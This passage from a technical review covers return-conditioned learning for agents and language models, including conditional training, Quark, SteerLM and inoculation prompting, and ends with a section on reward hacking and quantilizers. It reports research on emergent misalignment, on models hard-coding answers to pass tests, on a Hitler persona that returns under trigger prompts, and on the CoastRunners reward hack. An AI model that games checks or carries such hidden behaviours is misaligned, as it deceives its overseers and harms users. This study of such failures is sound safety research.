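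Nguyen, Zheng and Grover studied commands outside the training data more systematically in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They compared the decision transformer with the small return-conditioned network from Emmons and colleagues on three datasets for the Walker robot. The small network's return rose with the command until about the highest return in the data. Beyond that point, its return stayed high on two datasets but fell quickly on the third, a training history made up mostly of low-return trajectories. The decision transformer's return stayed level on all three.

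Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was stable because its attention layers ignored the unfamiliar command. They tested this by combining the return and the state, which the transformer normally receives as separate tokens, into a single token. The modified transformer followed its commands more closely, and its performance dropped quickly when the command went beyond the training data.

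Ignoring the command, described as a fault in the previous section, protects the agent when the command makes no sense. A design that forces the network to respond to its command may therefore make the agent more fragile when someone asks for too high a return.

Their remedy, called ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), has two parts. The first makes training use good trajectories more often. The algorithm sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and chooses a bin with probability

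P(bin) ∝ f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r_best − r_bin) / κ).

Here f is the share of trajectories in the bin, r_bin is their average return, r_best is the highest return in the data, λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between r_best and the 90th percentile of returns. If r_best is 100 and κ is 20, a bin that averages 95 and holds 1% of the trajectories gets a weight of about 0.39, while a bin that averages 20 and holds 30% gets about 0.018. Training uses the better bin about 22 times as often, although it contains far fewer trajectories.

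The other part, conservative regularisation, adds the constraint that the ordinary loss lacks. It adds a random amount to the returns-to-go of each trajectory in the top 5%, enough to raise the initial command to at least the highest return in the data. The target actions stay the same. If a trajectory earned 96, training might pair it with a command of 126, and the network learns to respond as it would to 96. The agent therefore learns to respond to an excessive command with nearly the best recorded behaviour, but it doesn't learn how to earn 126.

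The table shows scores when every agent received an expert's return as its command. The first three rows are for HalfCheetah, and the last is the average over nine datasets for three robots.

| Training data | Small network | Small network with CWBC | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Training history of a mediocre policy | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
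| Mediocre and expert policies | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The small network's scores are lower here than in the original work because Emmons and colleagues had tuned the command for each dataset. With the mediocre HalfCheetah data, weighting alone reduced the score from 16.2 to 4.0, while regularisation alone raised it to 40.7. Weighting mattered more in AntMaze, where the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and no command needs to exceed 1.

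A simpler remedy is to lower any excessive command to the highest return in the data. But the small network did best with a command of 0.8 times that return on one Walker dataset and 1.0 times on the other two, so the cap would still need tuning. Capping the command also rules out any attempt to do better than the data. Nguyen and colleagues report that agents trained with CWBC earned much more than the highest recorded return on Qbert and Seaquest when commanded to earn five times that return. But they did not expect agents to achieve every return they were asked for, and left open whether strong generalisation beyond the data is possible.

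### When good returns are too rare to learn from

Some possible returns occur so rarely in the data that the network has almost nothing to learn from, so their return coverage is low. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built an environment without randomness to show how quickly return coverage can shrink.

The agent's first action takes it to either a good state or a poor state. In each state, one action gives a reward every time the agent takes it, 1 in the good state and 0.5 in the poor one, and any other action ends the rewards. The behaviour policy takes the rewarded action 10% of the time in the good state and 50% of the time in the poor one. In the good state, a return of k requires k rewarded actions in a row, so its probability is proportional to 0.1^k. In the poor state, it requires 2k, so its probability is proportional to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k.

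If the behaviour policy chose both first actions equally often, a perfectly trained network would respond as follows:

| Commanded return | Chance of heading for the good state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 2% |

The return from the poor state can never exceed H/2, where H is the horizon, so only a command above H/2 would send the agent to the good state. The probability that a recorded trajectory has such a return is at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2), which is one in 200,000 for 10 steps and one in 20 billion for 20 steps.

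Extrapolation would make things worse in this example. Among the common returns, a higher return goes with a stronger preference for the poor state, so a network that continued this pattern would wrongly steer the agent toward the poor state when given a command for 8.

Dynamic programming can identify the best policy, which is to repeat the rewarded action in the good state, as long as the data include each individual transition often enough. No single trajectory has to go right throughout, and the number of episodes required does not have to grow exponentially with the horizon.

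Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where a point moved around a plane towards a goal in the centre. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. In one version, each step in the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step in a ring around it gave a reward of -1. The ring covered more area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained, and almost no trajectory had a positive return. Neither the decision transformer nor the small network learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, both performed well, though the value-based method IQL did better.

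Poor data can also hurt value learning. On a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, the return-conditioned methods beat TD3+BC, a simple value-based method that was unstable there. Value learning recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task. Return-conditioned methods suit data in which good trajectories are common, even if there are few trajectories overall.

### Why commands do not join trajectories together

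*Stitching* means combining good parts of different trajectories into a course of action that no single trajectory contains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small case that shows why return commands generally can't do it. There are three states, A, B and C, and each episode lasts two steps. The data contain three kinds of episode:

| Starting state | What the agent did | Return |
|---|---|---|
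| A | Went the wrong way | 0 |
| A | Went to C and took a worthless action | 0 |
| B | Went to C and took an action that pays 1 | 1 |

An agent in A should go to C and take the rewarded action. If its command is 1, it has no example to follow, because no episode that started in A received a reward. If its command is 0, it goes to C half the time, but the command is still 0 when it arrives, so it takes the unrewarded action. More episodes of the same kinds would not help. A value-based agent would learn from the episodes that started in B that C has a value of 1, so it would go from A to C.

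If someone raised the command from 0 to 1 when the agent reached C, a small network that receives only the current state would take the rewarded action, and the agent would succeed half the time. A decision transformer would still have no matching training example, because its input also shows that the episode began in A, and no training episode that began there included the rewarded action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the point simulation to test whether a network could still generalise correctly. In the easier dataset, some trajectories moved up from the start and others moved from the left side to the goal. The small network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. In a harder dataset, they added trajectories that moved from the start in an unhelpful direction, and the small network did no better than filtered cloning. It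 had succeeded on the easier dataset by following the most common behaviour until it reached states from which the recorded trajectories led to the goal, and the command had contributed little.

Ghugare and colleagues explain the failure in terms of generalisation. Supervised learning can be expected to work well on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose one traveller always goes from home to the station, and another always goes from the station to the museum. The data cover each half of the journey, but no training example starts at home with the museum as the goal, however many trips the travellers record. An agent given that command at home faces a different distribution from the one it trained on.

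Ghugare and colleagues also found that most of the test pairs of starting points and goals in the standard D4RL mazes already occurred together in the training data. This may explain why Emmons and colleagues got good results there with a simple network, and it makes success on those mazes weak evidence of stitching. Ghugare and colleagues then collected new maze data in which each policy stayed within its own region, and tested whether agents could travel between regions. Both the decision transformer and the simple network struggled. Ten times as much data barely improved the transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

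### Attempts to add stitching

Ghugare and colleagues fix this by adding the missing examples to the data. In the travel example, the algorithm takes an action recorded on the way to the station and finds another trajectory that passes close to the station. It picks a later point on that trajectory, such as the museum, and uses it as the command for the original action. The agent learns that heading for the station is also a way of heading for the museum. The change adds about five lines of code to an existing method.

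This *temporal data augmentation* improved both networks on five of six maze tasks. It also improved the small network on all four tasks with camera images, including the one with two keys, and the decision transformer on three of them. Performance rose by a factor of up to 2.5. But the method depends on identifying which states are close together, and two similar images may show places with a wall between them. Each new example also joins only two trajectories, and a journey through many regions may require joining more.

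Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that the usual countdown limits an agent to the total return of one recorded trajectory. In their example, three trajectories have returns of 80, 81 and 75, so an ordinary agent can at best be asked for 81, even though combining actions from the three would earn more. Their method, R²CSL, replaces the countdown with a new command at each step, which is the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state onward.

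In the case with states A, B and C, R²CSL commands 0 in A, because no episode from A had a higher return. If the agent reaches C, the command becomes 1 and the agent takes the rewarded action. It succeeds half the time, which is better than never but worse than the value-based agent. Liu and colleagues proved that their rule is always at least as good as a countdown from a recorded return. They also proved that a version which looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data allow, which only dynamic programming had done before.

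The rule is less safe when outcomes depend on chance, because the highest recorded return from a state may have been luck. In the earlier example, where one action reliably returns 0.99 and another returns 1 only 1% of the time, the rule would set the command to 1 and the policy would take the riskier action.

Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2021 to illustrate the decision transformer. They trained it on random walks through a small graph and had it generate the highest possible return at each node, which led it along the shortest paths. Liu and colleagues also describe several methods from the years between. One relabels the returns in the data with a Q-function, which brings back value learning. Another, the Elastic Decision Transformer, shortens the history given to the network, so that a poor start need not determine what follows. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023)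 combined return conditioning with a model of the environment.

Value learning may be neither the only way to achieve stitching nor a reliable one. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. Some learned by bootstrapping and others only from complete outcomes. In one test, agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A bootstrapping deep Q-network was almost perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. It sometimes put a box down too early, which created an arrangement that had never occurred during training.

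In another test, agents practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most methods did well, including two that did not bootstrap. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance both with and without bootstrapping, and network size had a bigger effect than whether a method bootstrapped.

This need not contradict the finding that extra layers did not help the decision transformer, because the agents in the box experiments were trained differently. They all learned to score actions by how well they led to a goal and then chose actions with high scores, rather than imitating recorded actions under a return command. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also collected 500 million steps of fresh experience for each agent, far more than Ghugare and colleagues used. The box experiments therefore leave open whether a much larger return-conditioned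 policy would learn to stitch.

### Deadlines that nobody practised

Upside-down reinforcement learning lets a user set a time limit as well as a return. But Srivastava and colleagues trained only on segments that ran to the end of an episode. Their training data included examples of earning a return of 50 in the last 20 steps of an episode, but none of earning 50 in 20 steps when the episode continued afterward. This made training easier because the network had fewer kinds of command to learn.

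Their tests of trained agents did not vary the time limit independently of the desired return either. In TakeCover and a delayed-reward version of InvertedDoublePendulum, they calculated the time limit from the desired return, because each step is worth a roughly fixed amount. In the remaining tasks, they used one time limit for every command. No agent therefore had to earn the same return under both a short and a long time limit.

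The best-known later methods avoided the question of how an agent handles deadlines before the end of an episode. The decision transformer has no horizon input, and the command for the small network from Emmons and colleagues always covers the rest of the episode. Srivastava and colleagues suggested training on segments of every length as future work, which would at least give an agent examples of these earlier deadlines.

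Some pairs of return and horizon are impossible. In TakeCover, which gives a reward of 1 per step, no agent can earn 500 in 300 steps. A reasonable command can also become impossible along the way. Suppose an agent can earn at most 2 per step and its command is to earn 100 in 60 steps. If it earns nothing in the first 15 steps, it can earn at most 90 in the remaining 45, but the command still requires 100. That combination cannot have appeared in the training data, so the network's next action is a guess.

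### Checking a command before acting on it

Srivastava and colleagues wrote that agents in stochastic environments generally need a way to judge whether a command is feasible. They suggested using the agent's experience to track realistic returns and horizons, which may depend on the starting state. Several of the methods above could help with this, although they were mostly built for other purposes.

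The easiest check compares the command with the highest return in the data. In the four-state environment, this catches "earn 3 from s₀" but misses "earn 2 from s₁", because a return of 2 occurs elsewhere in the data. R²CSL's estimate of the highest return recorded from each state would catch both. The estimate would also have to account for the horizon to catch "earn 2 from s₀ in two steps".

Comparing the command with a maximum return also fails to catch targets that fall in a gap between achievable returns, like the target of 50 in the previous section. A fuller check would estimate P(R | s), the probability that a recorded trajectory in state s went on to earn the return R. This probability is the denominator in the Bayes formula for the learned policy, so if it is close to zero, the policy had few or no examples to learn its response from. The multi-game decision transformer estimates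 such a distribution to choose its own commands.

The estimate can also change during an episode. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the decision transformer to predict returns in their grid world with a key and a door, and it updated its prediction in response to events such as picking up the key. A program could use such predictions to warn the operator when the agent has left the first room without the key and can no longer succeed.

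All of these checks rely on precedents, so they would also reject commands that are new but possible. They would reject the request for two keys, and they would wrongly rule out a return of 1 from state A. Recognising that this return is possible requires linking the episodes from A with those from B, which a value function does. But value estimates can be too high for actions that rarely occur in the data, so a check based on them may approve commands that the agent cannot carry out.

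If a command fails the check, the program can lower it or ask the operator for another. It should repeat the check at every step.

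## Commands for language models: quality labels, reward scores and length limits

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, so the methods described above apply to it with few changes. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the return is a score for the finished text. The command may be a label such as "good", a list of scores or a length limit.

### Why text suits this kind of training

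In text generation, choosing a token appends it to the text. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* points out that this makes the transitions deterministic, so a response's high score cannot be due to lucky transitions.

Chance can still affect the score. A risky joke may get the top rating from a few people and the lowest from everyone else. A model commanded to earn the top rating may then produce the joke instead of a reliably good answer, like the earlier gambling agent. An automatic grader that always gives the same text the same score removes this randomness, but the model then learns the grader's mistakes. In a longer conversation, the user's replies also add randomness, which most of the experiments below avoid by scoring a single passage or response.

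### Two labels: conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a command with only two values. They split the training text into sentences, or into lines for program code, and scored each one automatically. They put a "good" marker before those whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict all of this text, as in ordinary pretraining. To use the model, the user starts the text with the "good" marker.

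Korbak and colleagues called this conditional training and compared it to the decision transformer. Each label describes only the passage that follows it, so there is no return-to-go to update. Labelling short passages worked much better than labelling whole documents.

The experiments covered toxic language, personal information and Python code that breaks a style guide. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both small numbers by current standards. A classifier estimated the probability that a text was toxic at 0.0141 on average for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one.

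A simpler approach is to delete the bad text before training. Filtering produced better Python style than conditional training did, but it noticeably reduced general ability on two of the three tasks. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on standard language tests, probably because the model still learned from all the data. But it did worse than ordinary training on programming problems and produced less varied text.

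Labels worked better the earlier they were introduced in training. A model that saw labels throughout training produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when labels appeared only in the second half and 2.3 when they appeared only in the last tenth.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to draw out bad text, over ten rounds that built on the most successful prompts. For personal information, the model trained with labels throughout took all ten rounds to produce text as bad as a model given labels only late in training produced after one. Its output still kept getting worse with more rounds, so the "good" marker made bad text rarer but did not prevent it entirely.

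### Ranked labels and repeated practice: Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had already combined finer labels with repeated rounds of generation and training. Its algorithm has an existing model, GPT-2, continue a large set of prompts. It scores the continuations, sorts them into five equal groups from lowest to highest, and gives each group its own token. The model then trains on all five groups, with each group's token as the command, while a penalty keeps it close to the original GPT-2. After training, the model writes new continuations under the top token, and the algorithm adds these to the earlier ones, sorts them all again and repeats the cycle.

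As the pool improves, a continuation needs a higher score to reach the top group, so the same command comes to stand for better text. Upside-down reinforcement learning gets a similar effect by raising the desired return.

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, the policy gradient method from earlier sections, on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The model generated 25 continuations of each prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

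| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Same, on unfamiliar creative-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity on the first set of prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

The model also responded to the other tokens, and toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. But a token specifies only a rank within the pool, so a user cannot request a particular level of toxicity. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the tokens for the most toxic groups before releasing a model, which would make toxic text harder to request.

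Training on the top group alone reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 1.4% on the validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. The poorer examples therefore helped preserve the quality of the writing. When the model practised under randomly chosen tokens instead of the top one, the average toxicity of its worst continuations rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

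### Several scores at once: SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM, introduced in 2023, lets the user set several qualities of a response at once. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which one model learns to predict human ratings of nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4. This model then rates a collection of existing responses, and a second model, with 70 billion parameters, learns to write each response given the prompt and the ratings. At run time, a user could request high helpfulness and little humour, for example.

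According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), nothing in the original method explicitly makes responses match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 adds a training stage for this purpose. The model writes several responses, and training moves its probabilities towards

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) × P(a | x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and a is the set of requested ratings. This is Bayes' rule again. A response becomes more likely if the rating model gives it a high chance of earning the requested ratings.

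In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote scores with a decimal place into the prompt instead of using a few fixed levels. They scored recorded responses for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then rescaled the scores for each quality to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A training prompt might specify a helpfulness of 1.2 and a harmlessness of −0.4, followed by the response that earned those scores.

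Some useful combinations of scores are rare in such data, because most responses score near the middle and few score high on two conflicting qualities. Yang and colleagues therefore had the partly trained model attempt the rare combinations. They requested the maximum score on every quality except one, and a random score on that one. They scored the responses, kept only those in the top 30% on at least one quality, and trained the model on these, labelled with the scores they had earned. This is hindsight labelling with several scores, and it can add examples of a rare combination only if the model sometimes produces them.

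Users weight each quality by how much it matters to them, and the program turns these weights into commands. With two qualities, a quality with a weight of at least ½ gets the maximum score as its command. Suppose both scores range from −2 to 2 and the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The command is then 2 for helpfulness and 2 × 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 for harmlessness. Without the first factor of 2, the formula would give 0.8 and −0.8, and commands calculated that way produced worse trade-offs in the experiments.

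Yang and colleagues' method achieved better trade-offs between the scores than conventional reinforcement learning on their weighted sum. It took 153 GPU hours, including two rounds of generating new responses. The conventional method, which had to train a separate model for each of five sets of weights, took 1,477. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the test results, so the comparison of trade-offs does not show which responses people would prefer.

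Responses earned higher scores when the prompt requested higher scores. But tests in games and robots showed that agents can follow this trend and still miss the requested return by a wide margin, so a request for 1.0 may not produce a response that scores 1.0. Yang and colleagues also warn that malicious users could request scores that correspond to harmful responses.

Commands can be written feedback instead of numbers, as in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024). In that paper's experiments, a dialogue model trained with written feedback stayed close to the model it started from, while one trained with SteerLM moved far away and produced text with very high perplexity. The SteerLM version tested differed from the original in its data and training, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

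### Hundreds of commands in a separate channel

Most of these methods put the command in the same stream as the rest of the text, which can then compete with it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text),

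where the sum runs over the two sources. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the second factor for Reddit and pull the model's writing towards that style. If the source is a separate input, this factor disappears from the calculation.

Castillo and colleagues extended conditional training from two labels to 844 features of the coming text. They obtained the features from another language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. A command can switch each feature on, switch it off or leave it unspecified. A separate network processes the command, and the text cannot affect its computation. During training, the features come from the passage the model is about to predict, which is another form of hindsight labelling. If the user gives no command, the model predicts the features of the next passage and uses that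 prediction as the command, much as the multi-game decision transformer generated its own target returns.

The three-billion-parameter model was competitive with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in how strongly it could be steered. It resisted adversarial prompts much better, although it had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. Turning an ordinary request into the right features remains difficult. A simple search based on a one-sentence description found features with a similarity of only 0.03 to those fitted from examples, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned correction raised this to 0.41 on new concepts.

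### Inoculation prompting

In conditional training, the "bad" marker links unwanted text to a command nobody intends to use. *Inoculation prompting* does something similar during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves the request out when the model is in use. Two groups developed the technique at the same time.

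Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model learned to do both. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the cross-entropy loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Training then does little to make Spanish more likely in general. Instructions that did not describe the trait had little effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

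The technique can also limit *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour. The model still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction targeted general malice.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could learn something useful from flawed examples. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without that instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before fine-tuning. In other experiments,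 asking for the unwanted behaviour during training reduced reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, and toxicity in replies to online posts.

Instructions that strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best for inoculation. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. But small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The developer also has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and preliminary tests suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

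### When other prompts bring the trait back

The unwanted trait remains in the model and can return under prompts other than the original instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question used the same format as those examples. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at run time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of their answers.

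Restoring the training instruction brought the rate close to 100%. In some models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behaviour, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between models, and a second inoculation instruction worked much better: the behaviour returned only under very similar wording. Upside-down reinforcement learning relies on networks generalising from familiar commands to new ones, but here the same kind of generalisation also produced the unwanted behaviour under commands that should not trigger it.

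Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem is smaller when the model trains on its own responses. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions under the original instruction. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also eliminated misalignment under harmless and opposite instructions. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

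Later work has begun to explain and reduce these failures. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the trait if it produces internal activity similar to what the training instruction produces, and that this similarity is a better predictor than wording alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to a newly invented token, but prompts that negate the instruction often still trigger it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports more success with a variant called stratified inoculation. Under prompts that did not ask for the trait, it appeared less than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, though three differences were within the margin of error.

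### Length and effort

Length is an easy command to learn by hindsight labelling, because a program can count the tokens in any response. But a wrong 500-token answer is as good an example for the command "500 tokens" as a correct one. This is a drawback for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because their users want the best answer that fits the limit. Adding a label for correctness would help, but the data may contain no correct 500-token answer to a hard problem.

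Reinforcement learning can train for accuracy and length together. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1, from 2025, gives a model a problem and a requested length, then calculates

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|,

where α sets the penalty for missing the requested length. If α is 0.0003, a correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. The user still gives a command at run time, but the model learns to follow it by maximising reward. Suppose the model writes 1,500 tokens when asked for 500. Hindsight labelling would turn this into a good example of a 1,500-token answer, whereas L1 penalises it as a failure to follow the command.

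Many commercial reasoning models offer effort settings such as low, medium and high. These settings do not specify a length, so a user can check only whether higher effort brings longer reasoning and better answers.

### How common is this training?

Language models are fine-tuned on their own high-scoring responses as standard practice, but without a command, so the user has no score to adjust. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes this fine-tuning as a core part of the training that follows pretraining, and cites the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

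There is less evidence that companies train their models on such explicit commands. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 (2023), whose developers added toxicity labels to a fraction of its pretraining data. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, and that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. But Castillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that developers still leave alignment and control to the last 1% of training tokens or to adjustments at run time. This suggests that conditional pretraining has not become standard, although companies rarely publish their full training methods.

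## Does steering by command make agents safer?

An agent that maximises its reward may exploit any gap between that reward and what its designers wanted, a failure known as *reward hacking* or specification gaming. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It maximised its score by going in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race.

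A command-conditioned policy that learned from human play would probably race, because people who score well in a racing game mostly race. People's behaviour reflects preferences that nobody wrote into the reward. If the people in the recordings never knock over a vase, an agent that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. An agent that learns from recordings also breaks nothing while it learns, and its operator can ask for a good enough score instead of the highest possible one.

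Image generation shows the same contrast. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking a generator trained on captioned pictures for a cat produces an ordinary picture of one.

The argument only holds for tasks that people can do safely, even if they do them badly. Running a kitchen probably qualifies, but managing a power grid may not. An imitator also can't do much better than the best people it learned from. And if it drifts closer to the vase than anyone in the recordings did, it has no example to follow, just as the self-driving car has none once its wheels leave the road.

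### Three ways to ask for a high return

The command can be a fixed target, such as a return of 90. This resembles *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment after finding an acceptable one.

Another approach is to ask for a return in the top few percent of the data. Jessica Taylor proposed a general version of this, the *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises the proposal.

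The third option is exponential weighting, which makes each trajectory more likely by a factor of exp(R/β), as in the derivation of reward-conditioned policies.

Suppose that of 10,000 recorded trajectories, 9,500 earned a return of 50, 499 earned 90, and one earned 1,000 by exploiting a bug. The table shows how often a perfect imitator would produce each kind in a deterministic environment.

| Request | Earns 50 | Earns 90 | Uses the exploit |
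|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 4.99% | 0.01% |
| Exactly 90 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Top 5% of returns | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 100 | 40% | 3% | 57% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking of returns, so it treats an exploit that earns 1,000 the same as one that earns 91. Exponential weighting depends on the size of the return, and here it favours the exploit far more than good play. Capping returns at 100 would reduce the exploit's share to about 0.02%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends a bounded reward because it limits how far training can move a model from its starting point.

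Satisficing has its own weakness when the agent can plan freely. According to MIRI's summary, a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because doing so is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is rare in its base distribution. An agent that imitates recorded behaviour has the same protection.

### Exponential weighting is reinforcement learning with a penalty

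Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀ be the original distribution over trajectories, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The aim is to find the distribution π that maximises

E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average under π. The solution is the exponentially weighted distribution

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

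where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the return:

R(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

A reward-conditioned policy samples from π* if it draws its commands in proportion to P(R) exp(R/β). In the ideal case, it behaves exactly like a model trained with reinforcement learning and the penalty. Supervised training therefore does not in itself make an agent safer, and the choice of command matters more.

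The proof assumes that the agent can produce any distribution over trajectories. A model that writes text can do this, but an agent in a stochastic environment controls only its actions.

### How common can a rare behaviour become?

The quantilizer's main attraction is a simple bound. It keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and scales the remaining probabilities up by 1/q, so for any action a,

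Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. If a harmful behaviour has a probability of 0.0001 in the data, conditioning on the top 5% of trajectories raises it to at most 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, or one in 500. The same factor limits the expected cost of harm. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

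The bound applies to any command, with q as the share of the data that satisfies it. If one trajectory in 1,000 achieved the requested return, the probability of the harmful behaviour is at most 0.1. If only one in 10,000 did, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Low return coverage therefore makes a command less safe as well as harder to learn.

For a language model, q is the chance that a person would have written the prompt. Carey notes that this chance is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. A prompt that would begin one human text in a million could make a harmful continuation up to a million times as likely as it would be without the prompt.

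The filter also has to apply to the whole task. If an agent picks from the top 5% separately at each of four decisions, a sequence of choices can become up to 20⁴, or 160,000, times as likely. This helps explain why quantilizers do badly in repeated games, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges.

Even a valid bound is useful only if the data are fairly safe to begin with. Carey treats true performance as the sum of the stated reward U and a hidden part I that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the demonstrators k on average, then

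average true performance ≥ average stated reward − k / q.

Suppose the demonstrators lose half a point on average in ways the reward doesn't measure. With q at 5%, the agent could lose up to 10 points on average in these ways, so selection is certain to help only if it raises the stated reward by more than 10 points. The stated reward may leave out some mistakes, but *When to use quantilization* explains that these should not be mistakes the demonstrators often make.

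The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, because the demonstrators' great successes might offset their disasters while the selected actions include only the disasters. Carey proved that only plain imitation has any guarantee under this assumption. *when to use quantilization* considers the assumption more realistic for a fully general autonomous task, whose side effects could reach far into the future.

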